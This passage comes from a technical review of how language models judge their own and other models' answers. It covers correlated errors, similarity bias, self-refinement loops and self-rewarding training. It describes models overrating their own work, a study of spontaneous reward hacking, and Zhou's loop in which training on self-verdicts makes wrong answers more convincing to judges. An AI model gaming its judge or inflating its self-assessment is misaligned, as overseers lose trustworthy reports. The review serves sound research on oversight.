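The 71% figure should not be assumed to hold for other kinds of question. When Jin and colleagues compared five models on samples of medical and everyday images, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on the everyday images. That comparison covered only models judging themselves, so it does not show whether own-error dependence is also weaker on everyday images.

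Image questions also remove a common advantage of judging, which is that checking an answer is often easier than finding it. To check the solution of an equation, a model can put the number back into the equation, which is easier than solving it. To check which organ a scan shows, it has to look at the scan and decide again. Checking the bus answer is more like checking the scan, since the natural way to check the sum is to redo it, while checking a program with unit tests is more like checking the equation.

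*PROVE* (2026), another study of medical image questions, found the same pattern in four models, including GPT-5.4. Each was worst at judging its own answers. The AUROC, which measures how well a judge's scores separate right answers from wrong ones, was 0.726 when models judged themselves and 0.821 when GPT-5.4 judged the other models' answers. This gap reflects the judges' skill as well as authorship, because GPT-5.4 was by far the strongest judge. It scored 0.801 even on its own answers, while the other three scored between 0.642 and 0.648 on theirs.

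The evidence from text is mixed. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) reports that judges accept more wrong solutions from themselves and from their own model family, and that false acceptance rises as the judge's own solutions more closely resemble the writer's. In Roytburg and colleagues' control, which compared pairs of text answers, the average excess for a judge's own worse answers was about 5 points. That is well below the 17.6 points for medical images, but the tests differ in too many ways to attribute the gap to the images.

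*Hard2Verify* (2025) had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 check their own and each other's proofs for difficult maths problems, step by step. Gemini and GPT-5 both had the most trouble finding errors in Gemini's proofs, so Gemini's poor result on its own work may reflect errors that are hard to spot rather than own-error dependence. All three judges found Claude's errors the easiest to catch. Claude's higher catch rate on its own proofs may not mean it was stricter with itself, because it was the weakest of the three writers and marked nearly everything as correct. These results are raw rates with no term for the writer, so they cannot separate a judge's leniency towards itself from the difficulty of its mistakes.

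### When two models choose the same wrong answer

Own-error dependence compares how readily a model misses its own errors with how readily it misses other models' errors, so it depends on how much those errors differ. If every model wrongly gets 55 for the bus sum, each will accept the others' answer as readily as its own. The odds ratio would then be 1, even though every model would miss its own mistake.

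Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often different models make the same mistake. They used the published answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard. For each pair of models, they calculated how often both chose the same wrong option on the questions that both got wrong. Including questions that both got right would make two good models look similar even if their mistakes had nothing in common.

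Each Helm question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would choose the same one a third of the time. The models actually agreed 60% of the time on average. On HuggingFace, where most questions have nine wrong options, they agreed 42.3% of the time on average, compared with 12.7% by chance. Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would by chance.

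A second regression tested which pairs of models agree most. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer added 6.6 points to the agreement rate, and sharing an architecture added 7.6. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 5 points more often on HuggingFace and 13.5 points more often on Helm. Sharing a developer added only 2.2 points on Helm. Choosing two very accurate models may therefore increase shared errors by more than choosing a judge from another company reduces them.

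Models with different names may be the same underlying model. A Google model (text-unicorn) and one from the company Writer (palmyra-x-v3) gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two were related.

Kim and colleagues then simulated judges by using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Such a judge overrates models less accurate than itself, often more so if they come from the same developer, because it marks the mistakes they share as correct. It also underrates more accurate models, because it rejects correct answers to questions it gets wrong.

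The same simulation shows what happens to self-filtering if the judge only solves the question again. A model that always gives the same answer would agree with itself every time, so T and F would both be 100% and the filter would remove nothing. A different model would do better. If it is wrong on half of the questions the first model gets wrong, and chooses the same wrong option in 60% of those, it accepts 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the first model's mistakes. The 60% comes from Helm, but the half is invented, because the agreement rate covers only questions that both models get wrong and doesn't measure how often that happens.

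Real judges can do more than this, because they read a written answer and may find a flaw in reasoning they could not have produced themselves. Kim and colleagues also point out that their measure treats all wrong options alike. Some are more tempting than others, and careful people might choose them too. High agreement can therefore reflect how the questions were written as well as similarities between the models.

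### Similar models get higher scores

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that covers all the questions, not just those that both models get wrong. Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA, compares how often two models agree with how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

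The observed agreement is calculated from the probabilities each model gives to the options. If one model gives two options probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, they agree with probability 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58. The expected agreement is how often they would agree if each model were right at its usual rate and spread its mistakes evenly over the wrong options.

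Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time on questions with four options. Unrelated models would both be right on 64% of the questions and would choose the same wrong option on 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/3, or 1.3%, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If the two models agree on 75%, their CAPA is (0.75 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.28, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 is the maximum. If they were right only 60% of the time, the same 75% agreement would give a CAPA of 0.57, because much more of the agreement must come from shared mistakes.

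Goel and colleagues tested whether similarity affects grades. Nine judges, who did not have the correct answers, marked free-text answers by 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of hard problems in 14 subjects. The team calculated similarity from the same models' multiple-choice answers to those questions.

Judges gave higher scores to models more like themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

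The 0.84 overstates the effect, because a good judge gives good models higher scores and is also more similar to them. After the team controlled for the accuracy of the model under test, the correlation was between 0.35 and 0.65 and still significant for all nine judges. Similarity had a larger effect on the scores of the smaller judges, while the more capable judges' scores depended more on accuracy.

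These scores combine correct and incorrect approvals, so they cannot be used directly in the filter formula. A judge may accept more of a similar model's correct answers as well as more of its mistakes. The results also show only a correlation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to a judge without also making it worse. Two models can also choose the same options in a multiple-choice test but make different mistakes in long written answers.

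Goel and colleagues also tested whether similarity grows with ability. They divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in its own group. Average similarity, measured by CAPA, was higher in the more accurate groups. The trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models, and hard questions explained little of it. The models date from early 2025 or before, so the study does not show whether the trend has continued.

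If it has, own-error dependence could appear to shrink as models improve, because the judge would still miss its own errors but would also miss more errors in text it didn't write. A low odds ratio is therefore a good sign only if F is also low.

Goel and colleagues also trained larger models on labels from smaller ones, and the larger models improved more when the two had made different mistakes before training. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in their accuracy. A less similar model may be a better source of training labels, but this experiment tested labels for set questions, not approved revisions.

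### Nine judges and about two independent opinions

Shared errors also limit what a developer gains by asking several judges. If n judges have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they provide about as much evidence as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 in a panel of nine, which gives 9 / 4.13, or 2.18. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. Some of those 51 may have had a wrong gold label, which would make nine correct judges look as if they shared a mistake.

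*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones on its main set of preference comparisons, and to 3.36 and 2.89 on two other sets. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labels for online shops, 21 combinations of judge model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent judges. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 between judges of the same model family and 0.34 between judges of different families, so changing the family reduced the overlap but left most of it.

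An average correlation can hide the worst case, in which every judge misses the same few mistakes. The filter described earlier accepts 63 good revisions and 9 flawed ones. Suppose that 6 of the 30 flawed revisions contain a mistake no judge can detect, and that each judge independently accepts one in eight of the other 24. One judge then accepts 6 + 3 = 9 flawed revisions. If two judges must both approve, the number falls to about 6.4. If their errors were independent across all 30 flawed revisions, it would fall to 2.7.

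Adding judges cannot bring the number below six, and each judge also rejects some good revisions. If each judge independently rejects a tenth of the good revisions, accuracy rises from 87.5% with one judge to 89.9% with two, then falls to about 80% with ten. These numbers are invented, but *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) describes the same limit as a "blind-spot ceiling" and works out the mathematics for a series of checks.

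That paper cites Tsui's figure of 64.5% as evidence that real blind spots are large, describing it as the share of self-generated errors that survive self-checking. The figure actually measures a relative drop in correction, and it is weak evidence of how many mistakes every judge would miss.

### A different kind of judge makes the same mistakes

Most of these judges are language models that write out an answer or a verdict, so a judge that works differently might have different blind spots. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this with two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider. A decision model takes a text and a list of criteria and returns a probability for each permitted verdict, without writing an explanation. They compared these with three fast, lower-priced language models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek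 V4.1 Flash.

All the judges marked the same 5,003 text-criterion pairs, taken from seven public benchmarks with human ratings. The texts included chemistry answers, essays by learners of English, and dialogues. The experiment measures shared errors in judging rather than self-preference, because it did not compare judges' verdicts on their own writing with their verdicts on other text.

Rao and Callison-Burch took the cases where a decision model gave the wrong verdict and counted how often the language models gave the same wrong verdict. Two strict judges would often agree by chance, so as a baseline for each error, the researchers calculated how often the same language model gave that wrong verdict to other texts with the same criterion and the same human label. If a judge gives a 2 to half of the texts that people rated 3 for grammar, and its errors are independent of the decision model's,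 it will repeat a mistaken 2 about half the time.

They took 12 of each decision model's most confident errors from each of seven groups of texts rated on a scale. With three language models, this gave 252 verdicts for each decision model.

| Decision model | Verdicts that repeated its error | Expected if errors were independent |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 242 of 252 (96.0%) | 50.3% |
| Decider | 218 of 252 (86.5%) | 47.9% |

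More expensive models from the same three vendors did little better, repeating 94.8% of Jev's confident errors and 79.8% of the Decider's. Across all of Jev's errors, confident or not, the language models repeated them more often than the baseline in each of the seven groups, by 8.6 points for the learners' essays and by 18.8 to 34.2 points for the other six.

The essays were also an exception for the Decider. All 36 of the language models' verdicts on its most confident essay errors were wrong, but they matched its exact verdict no more often than the baseline. In 20 of the 36, the language models gave an even lower rating than the Decider. Judges can fail on the same texts without giving the same wrong verdict, and a measure that counts only identical verdicts does not count these shared failures.

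The shared errors may be less serious than the test makes them look. The main sample has only 84 errors per decision model. Of Jev's 72 confident errors in groups with more than one human rater, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed with each other, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable opinions. The human raters also used each benchmark's own instructions, while the judges used versions that Rao and Callison-Burch had rewritten. If the new versions left out a rating convention, every judge would miss it.

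The two kinds of judge may also be more alike than their designs suggest. The Decider is a further-trained version of a language model, Qwen3.8-27B, and its training code used a close relative of GPT-5.6 Luna to label some examples. TypeSafe has not disclosed Jev's training data. Shared training could therefore explain part of the overlap, but the overlap would be a problem for a filter whatever its cause.

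Rao and Callison-Burch measured the effect of the overlap by combining the judges. They kept the decision model's verdict when it was confident and used a language model's verdict otherwise. Starting with Jev and using the three cheaper language models improved accuracy by at most 2.7 points over the best single judge, even with the confidence threshold chosen on the test data itself, which inflates the result. The language model was never given the cases that the decision model got wrong with confidence, and it would have repeated nearly all of those errors.

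## What happens over repeated rounds of revision and training

The filters described so far run once, but a developer can also repeat the loop in two ways. The model can keep revising one answer while its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) stay fixed, or the developer can train the model on its own verdicts and repeat the process with the new model. Mistakes that survive repeated training can spread further than those that survive repeated revision, because they can affect every later answer instead of just one.

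### Revising the same text ten times

In the paper *Pride and Prejudice*, models including GPT-4 and Gemini revised their own translations over ten rounds. In each round, the model listed the errors in its translation, rewrote it, and listed the errors in the new version. The new version replaced the old one only if it scored higher. Scores started at 0 and dropped by 1 point for each minor error and 5 for each major error, to a minimum of −25.

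One Yoruba sentence was about mice that used to have diabetes but no longer did. GPT-4's first translation reversed this, describing healthy rats that had developed the disease.

| Version | Human score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| First translation | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | −12 | −10 |
| Second revision | −11 | 0 |

The second revision still said that healthy rats became diabetic, but GPT-4 no longer found any errors. It had changed "at this point" to "presently" and "he added" to "he elaborated".

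The study's main measure is bias, the average of the model's score minus the true score. The second revision has a bias of 0 − (−11) = 11 points. Because large errors in opposite directions can cancel out in an average, the team also calculated distance skewness. For scoring errors x₁ to xₙ,

distance skewness = 1 − (sum of |xᵢ − xⱼ|) / (sum of |xᵢ + xⱼ|)

where both sums run over every i and j. It is 0 when overestimates and underestimates mirror each other, as with errors of −3 and +3, and 1 when every error is the same overestimate. Errors of 2 and 4 give 0.83.

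Most of the translations had no human scores, so an automatic metric compared them with reference translations instead. As a check, one graduate student scored 50 Yoruba translations per model from before the first revision and 50 from the tenth round.

| Model | Human score, start → round 10 | Model's own score, start → round 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −15.0 → −15.1 | −6.9 → −0.5 |
| GPT-3.5 | −22.2 → −21.9 | −2.6 → −0.03 |
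| Gemini | −17.3 → −18.3 | −8.9 → −0.7 |

After ten rounds, all three models rated their own translations as nearly perfect, but the translations had not improved. GPT-4's skewness rose from 0.45 to 0.69.

The paper describes this as self-bias that grows with each round. However, the rule for accepting revisions would produce some growth even if the judge had no bias on average. Suppose every version of a translation deserves a score of −11, and the judge's score is 4 points too low, exactly right or 4 points too high with equal probability. The loop keeps whichever version scores highest, so after ten revisions there is a 99% chance that the surviving version is one the judge overrated at −7.

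Selection can increase the bias substantially. In the paper's own data, Llama 2 7B's bias was 8.8 points when it scored a single translation of each sentence and 20.9 points when it picked the one it rated highest out of 32. Selection cannot explain the initial bias, though, since GPT-4 already overrated its translations by about 8 points before revising anything.

Repeated revision did improve some things. Later translations scored higher on an automatic metric for fluency and ease of understanding. In another task, the models had to write a text containing about 30 given words, and a missing word is much easier to spot than a reversed meaning in Yoruba. GPT-3.5 included every word about 2% of the time at first and 20% of the time by the fifth round, although its estimate of its own performance rose faster.

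GPT-4 could also fix the diabetes sentence, but it needed another model to find the errors. The team replaced GPT-4's feedback with feedback from a model that had access to the reference translation. This model marked each error's location, type and severity but did not supply corrections. The human score then rose from −11 to −2 and then to −1.

### The effect of a shared history

In the translation loop, the model saw only the latest version. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when the judge can also see earlier rounds. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each edited 23 college application essays for five rounds. The same model acted as author and judge, scoring each draft from 1 to 10 and suggesting improvements. Three human annotators also graded every draft, and none of them saw two drafts of the same essay.

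The team added an offline judge, which was the same model with the same grading rubric but no access to the earlier drafts and feedback. With GPT-3.5, the judge inside the conversation scored the edited essays much higher than the annotators did. Its scores levelled off in the last round, while the annotators' scores fell. The offline judge's scores stayed close to the annotators' scores.

The shared conversation looks like a more important cause of the diverging scores than the shared model. Pan and colleagues suggest that the scores diverged because the author and judge were the same model and relied on the same misleading signs of quality, but the offline judge was also the same model and should have made the same mistakes. The gap with the annotators was larger when the author and judge both saw three earlier rounds than when both saw one, and it was no longer statistically significant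 when they saw different numbers of rounds. This fits Khullar and colleagues' finding that a model rates its own work higher when it appears in the model's own turn of the conversation.

GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and the annotators' scores for its essays rose in the later rounds. For GPT-3.5, the judge and the annotators both found continued improvement only in grammar and punctuation, which are again easy to check. These are old models and a small set of essays, so the result is better evidence that hiding the history helps than of how much a current model would inflate its scores.

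A judge that cannot detect a mistake may accept a wrong answer even when the history is hidden from it. Jin and colleagues ran a five-turn loop in which a fresh copy of the model judged the current answer to a medical image question, and the model then received the verdict and explanation and answered again. They tested 200 questions for each combination of six models and five datasets, for a total of 6,000 runs. Depending on the dataset, 66.9% to 96.0% of initially wrong answers were still wrong and accepted at the end, and only 1.5% to 5.9% were corrected.

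Most of the wrong answers that the judge ever accepted were accepted on the first verdict. Over the five turns, the share of initially wrong answers accepted at least once grew by only 9 to 15 percentage points, to an average of 87.7%. Asking the same judge again mostly produced the same verdict. If the verdicts had been independent, each with the 71% acceptance rate of a single verdict, almost every wrong answer would have been accepted at least once.

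Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%, so the loop also turned some right answers into wrong ones. The wording of the feedback may have contributed, because it called for "a corrected answer" whatever the verdict. In a separate run on two of the datasets, one model lost 17.2 points while another barely changed. Jin and colleagues warn that this does not show that every feedback loop makes answers worse.

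### Training on the model's own verdicts

Training adds a further problem, because the model can learn what gets past the judge. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested this with school maths problems from GSM8K. In the main experiment, each round had four steps:

1. Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, wrote four answers to each of 128 training questions.
2. The same model scored each answer from 0 to 1 without seeing the correct answer. A score of 0.5 or more counted as acceptance.
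3. Zhou paired an accepted answer with a rejected answer to the same question.
4. Direct preference optimisation on these pairs updated the model, which then began the next round.

Zhou then checked the model's answers to 1,319 test questions against the known solutions. Zhou did not show these solutions to the judge or use them in training. The loop is similar to Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding method, which also has no revision step.

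Across three runs with different random seeds, the share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The judge–truth gap, the share accepted minus the share correct, grew from 50.7 points before training to 73.5 points, so the judge's initial leniency accounted for over two-thirds of the final gap. When Zhou extended the loop to five rounds, the acceptance rate remained near 90% and accuracy stayed flat.

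The higher acceptance rate could mean that training had made the judge more lenient. To rule this out, Zhou had the original, untrained model judge the answers to a subset of 128 questions. It accepted 65% of the wrong answers written before training and 89% of those written after, so the answers themselves had become more convincing. The accepted wrong answers were neatly laid out and shorter on average than before, but their arithmetic was faulty.

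By the filter formula, about 28% of the answers the judge accepted before training were right, compared with about 21% after training. Keeping only the accepted answers raised accuracy by about 7 points over the unfiltered answers before training, and by about 1 point after.

Zhou ran a control experiment to test whether the training method itself caused the inflation. It used the same method and data but chose the pairs by checking answers against the known solutions. The judge–truth gap changed by less than 1 point, and accuracy rose by 3 points. The inflation therefore came from rewarding the judge's approval. The control also makes the flat accuracy less surprising, since even perfect grading improved this model by only 3 points in so short a run.

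### Do the learned errors convince other judges?

If the model had learned only the quirks of its own judge, another judge would catch the new errors. Zhou had several other models judge the answers from one run. The table shows how many wrong answers each judge accepted.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (same model) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5% | 83.3% |
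| Qwen3-14B | 56.9% | 76.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all accept | 43.8% | 55.2% |

Every judge accepted more wrong answers after training, although only Qwen3-4B had been used in it. The increase was 25.5 points for Qwen3-4B, 15.4 for Gemma and 8.8 for Llama, so some of what the model learned was specific to its training judge, but much of it also worked on unrelated models. Despite its smaller increase, Gemma accepted slightly more of the wrong answers than Qwen3-4B did. Repeated training can therefore inflate scores even if the judge shows no favouritism, as long as it is lenient towards a kind of mistake that the model can learn to make.

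Requiring judges from all three model families to approve an answer kept out more errors but did not stop the rise. The table shows the run with the smallest rise. Across all three runs, the panel's rate rose on average from 43.6% to 65.1%. When Zhou trained the model on the panel's verdicts, it learned to satisfy all three judges, and a Qwen3-14B judge not used in the training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers to 85%.

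Zhou repeated the loop five times with Gemma-3-12B as both writer and judge. In three runs, the acceptance rate rose from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed at about 24%. The acceptance rate did not rise in the other two. In the three inflated runs, the share of answers that reached the length limit also rose, from 14% to at least 40%, so the judge may have been more likely to accept longer answers. The effect was weaker with Llama-3.1-8B, a much stricter judge that accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers at the start.

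### How large the gap can get

The size of the gap depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. With a, T and F as in the filter formula (accuracy, true acceptance rate and false acceptance rate), the judge accepts aT of the answers correctly and (1 − a)F wrongly, so

judge–truth gap = aT + (1 − a)F − a = (1 − a)F − a(1 − T)

The last term is the share of answers that are right but rejected, which can only reduce the gap. Since F cannot exceed 1,

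judge–truth gap ≤ 1 − a

A model that is right 20% of the time can have a gap of up to 80 points, and one that is right 90% of the time can have a gap of up to 10. Zhou calculated this limit from the accuracy before training and compared it with the gap after training.

| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, maths, little reasoning | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points |
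| Qwen3-8B, maths, little reasoning | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points |
| Qwen3-4B, maths, full reasoning | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points |
| Qwen3-4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points |

The limit follows mostly from arithmetic, although Zhou calls it falsifiable. A judge cannot accept more than 100% of the answers, so the gap cannot exceed the model's current error rate. The gap could exceed the limit in the table only if training lowered the model's accuracy. The measured gaps are more informative. In the two settings with little reasoning, training brought the gap to within 6 points of its maximum.

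A judge can be poor even when the gap is small. In the maths setting with full reasoning, the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because there were few wrong answers to accept.

### How far Zhou's result reaches

Zhou deliberately lowered the models' accuracy by requiring answers in a fixed format and switching off the normal reasoning step. Qwen3-4B solves about 93% of the same problems when it works through them first. Zhou also limited the judge's whole reply to 256 tokens, which left little room to check a calculation. When Zhou required the judge to solve the problem before judging, it caught nearly all of the errors. The experiment is best read as showing what happens when a model with reduced accuracy trains against a judge that has little room to check its answers.

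The paper is a single-author preprint. Its models had at most 14 billion parameters, and several of the secondary results rest on 128 questions. The full training loop ran mainly on school maths, which current leading models solve easily. Those models still make mistakes on harder problems, but nobody has shown whether the same loop would exploit those mistakes to the same degree.

One of Zhou's tests did allow normal reasoning, and it involved no training. Qwen3-1.7B wrote 16 programs for each of 120 recent coding problems, then picked one that it judged to be correct. The judge–truth gap rose from 20 points with one program to choose from to 58.8 points with 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed their unit tests rose only from 27% to 29%. As with the 32 translations, the larger choice mainly gave the judge more chances to make a mistake.

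### What the theory of self-rewarding guarantees

Self-rewarding training has also produced real gains, and *Why Self-Rewarding Works* offers a mathematical explanation for them. In the experiments it cites, models improved quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off. Its theory covers a simplified loop in which the rewards are the model's log-probabilities instead of scores from a grading prompt.

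In this loop, the ideal update raises the probability of every answer to the same power, greater than 1, and rescales them to add up to 1. This widens the lead of the answer already ahead. Suppose that in the bus example, the model assigns a probability of 60% to the wrong answer (15 minutes to spare) and 40% to the right one (5 minutes). If the power is 2, the wrong answer's probability rises to 69% after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three. The right answer would have risen in the same way if it had started at 60%.

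The theorem limits how often the model remains unsure of its own favourite answer. After R rounds with n training pairs in each, the chance that the model gives its favourite a probability of 1 − δ or less is at most about

1/(γδ√n) × [1/√c + √κ₀ / (1 + √(nc))^((R−1)/2)]

leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. Here c is the lowest probability that the model gives to its favourite answer on any prompt in any round, and γ is the smallest lead, in log-probability, of a favourite over the runner-up. The starting model's uncertainty is κ₀, the average of 1 divided by the probability of its favourite. The theorem also assumes realizability, which means that the ideal updated model is among those that training can reach.

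The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with more data. The term containing κ₀ shrinks exponentially with more rounds, which the paper presents as the reason repetition lets a model recover from a bad start. But c also covers the starting model, so κ₀ is at most 1/c, and the κ₀ term is never larger than the term that extra rounds leave unchanged. Under the theorem as stated, extra rounds can therefore cut the bound by at most half.

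The theorem defines "failure" as low confidence, without reference to a gold label, so the model that ends up 96% sure of 15 minutes counts as a success. The paper acknowledges that the early rounds make the model consistent with itself and do not fit it to outside preferences, but it goes too far in calling this a safeguard against a flawed model amplifying its own biases. The bound concerns a starting model's lack of confidence, and the same process strengthens its confident mistakes.

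The theory is still useful because it identifies a case in which self-rewarding should work. If a model's most likely answer is usually right but the model often samples a worse one, making the model more consistent will raise its accuracy.

### Two internal judges that disagree

A model trained this way has two sources of reward. One is the verdict it gives when prompted to grade an answer. The other is implicit in direct preference optimisation, and measures how much more probable an answer is under the trained model than under a reference model. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025; a different team from the Zhou of the maths experiment) trained Mistral-7B for three rounds by Yuan and colleagues' method and checked how often the two rewards agreed.

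They disagreed on about half of the pairs, as often as they would by chance. On new pairs, disagreement rose from 49.5% in the first round to 52.5% in the third. On pairs the model had already trained on, it fell only from 50.0% to 48.3%. The team suggests that the model may have become a better judge and now rejects its earlier labels, or that its judging may not have improved. Either way, many of the labels it trained on were unreliable.

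To fix this, Zhou and colleagues trained the two rewards to agree and used only the pairs on which the rewards agreed for preference training. They report a 14% improvement in length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, and better results than standard self-rewarding. A GPT-4 model judged these comparisons, so the reported gain depends on another language model's judgements rather than the trained model's judgements of its own answers. The team also penalised long answers and averaged over four versions of the grading prompt, so agreement between the rewards may not account for the whole improvement.

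This consistency check removes random errors, such as a verdict that changes with the order of the answers, but it does not catch a mistake that both rewards share, like the one in the bus sum.

### When training improves answers and when it inflates scores

Zhou's maths results and the gains from self-rewarding can both be right, because the same judge produces very different training signals depending on how often the writer is correct. Before training, Qwen3-4B had a T of about 96% and an F of about 65% as a judge. If accepted and rejected answers are paired at random, these rates and the model's accuracy determine the training signal from each pair. The last column uses the same judge with the accuracy from the full-reasoning setting.

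| Accepted answer | Rejected answer | Share of pairs at 20.9% accuracy | Share of pairs at 83.6% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| right | wrong | 27% | 58% |
| wrong | wrong | 70% | 8% |
| wrong | right | 2% | 4% |
| right | right | 1% | 30% |

At 20.9% accuracy, most pairs contain two wrong answers, so the model can learn from them only which mistake the judge rates higher, whereas at 83.6%, most pairs favour a right answer over a wrong one. These figures are rough, because both answers in a real pair come from the same question and some questions are harder than others, but they show why inflation was worst where accuracy was low.

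Whether repeated revision helps also depends on whether the judge can detect the mistake. Revision helped with missing words and punctuation but failed with reversed meanings and medical images, where the judge could not detect the errors. Correcting those errors depends on new information, such as the reference translation that allowed GPT-4 to fix the diabetes sentence.

A developer can estimate the risk before training by multiplying F by the share of wrong answers, which gives the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted. For Qwen3-4B this was 0.65 × 0.79, or about 51%. Zhou found that settings with a higher figure generally inflated more later. The figure cannot predict whether a particular run will inflate, since all five Gemma runs started with the same figure and only three inflated. F also changes during training. Qwen3-4B's rose from 65% at the start to 91%, so a developer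 has to repeat the labelled check in every round, on answers from the current model.

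## Using a different model as judge

Cross-model judging means having a model other than the generator judge the revisions. It helps to the extent that the second model catches mistakes the first one misses. If both models add 40 and 25 and get 55, using the second model adds expense without catching the error.

### How much a judge adds

Verifier gain, the rise in accuracy that filtering brings, measures what a particular judge does for a particular generator. With a, T and F as in the filter formula (accuracy, true acceptance rate and false acceptance rate),

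verifier gain = a(1 − a)(T − F) / (aT + (1 − a)F)

A judge adds little when the generator is very good, because there are few wrong answers to remove. For example, a judge that accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of flawed ones raises the share of good answers among those accepted from 50% to 75% when the generator is right half the time, but only from 90% to 96.4% when it is right 90% of the time.

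*When Does Verification Pay Off?* introduced the measure to predict the results of rejection sampling, in which a generator keeps answering a question until the judge accepts an answer. The paper tested the prediction by pairing 12 generators with the same 12 models as judges and allowing up to ten attempts per question. The gain calculated from one round of verdicts correlated with the actual improvement, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

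A training filter usually drops a rejected answer instead of asking for another, so its gain in accuracy can come entirely from leaving out hard questions. Suppose a generator always gets 50 questions right and always gets another 50 wrong. The judge above accepts 45 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so accuracy rises from 50% overall to 75% among the accepted answers. Rejection sampling would gain nothing, because the generator never gets the hard questions right, however many times it tries. For the same reason, the filter gives the generator no new right answers to learn from.

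### Judging oneself, a relative or a stranger

The study covered 37 open-weight models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and nine sets of questions on maths, logic puzzles, science, common sense and general knowledge. Its main comparison used the 21 models with post-training, which turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. The judge reasoned about each answer before giving its verdict. The prompt presented every answer as a student's, so it didn't reveal which model wrote it.

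Gains were smallest when models judged their own answers, slightly larger when they judged answers from other models in their family, and largest when they judged answers from other families. Models that solved more problems accepted more wrong answers from themselves and other models in their family, but slightly fewer from other families. The strongest families, Qwen3 and DeepSeek, gained almost nothing from judging their own answers, while the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models did gain.

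Post-training widened this difference. It raised average solving accuracy by 8.2% for Qwen2.5 and 35.4% for Qwen3. Afterward, both families accepted more of their own wrong answers and gained less from judging themselves, but they became more useful as judges of other families' answers.

Part of the advantage of judging across families comes from how the team averaged the results, which was by judge. When a strong model judges itself, the writer is also strong and leaves few errors to remove. Many of the writers it judges from other families are weak, some with less than a billion parameters, so the same T and F would produce a larger gain. To isolate the effect of the judge and writer being related, a study would have to keep the writer fixed and change only the judge.

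The family labels also separate some related models. The DeepSeek models in the study are Qwen models that DeepSeek trained further on the output of its R1 model, yet the study counts a Qwen judge marking their answers as cross-family. It also treats the base and post-trained versions of a model as different families. If these related models share mistakes, an unrelated judge would do better than the cross-family average.

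Gains were also larger for school and competition maths, Sudoku and logical formulas than for factual knowledge. This fits the earlier contrast between equations, which are easier to check than to solve, and medical scans, which are not.

### Judges that write similar solutions

The team also measured how similar two models' solutions were, rather than relying on family names. A separate program turned each solution into a list of numbers representing its content, and the team compared these lists using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. There were 24 pairs of models from the same family and 108 from different families.

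The link described earlier between similarity and false acceptance held both across and within model families. Verifier gain also fell significantly as similarity rose across families, but the gains within families were too small to show a clear trend.

An appendix repeats the analysis using the average log-probability the judge assigns to each token of the writer's text. The team subtracted each writer's average across all judges, so the comparison is mostly between different judges reading the same writer, which partly answers the objection about weak writers. The slope for false acceptance was 0.459 across families and 0.238 within them. If the acceptance rates are fractions, a judge from another family that assigns each token a probability about 10% higher accepts about 4.6 percentage points more of the wrong answers.

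The gain fell across families (a slope of −0.183) but rose slightly within them (+0.043), although the paper describes both as falls. The analysis also doesn't control for differences between judges, so a model that is good at predicting text and generally lenient could produce some of the pattern.

### Models that have already checked their work

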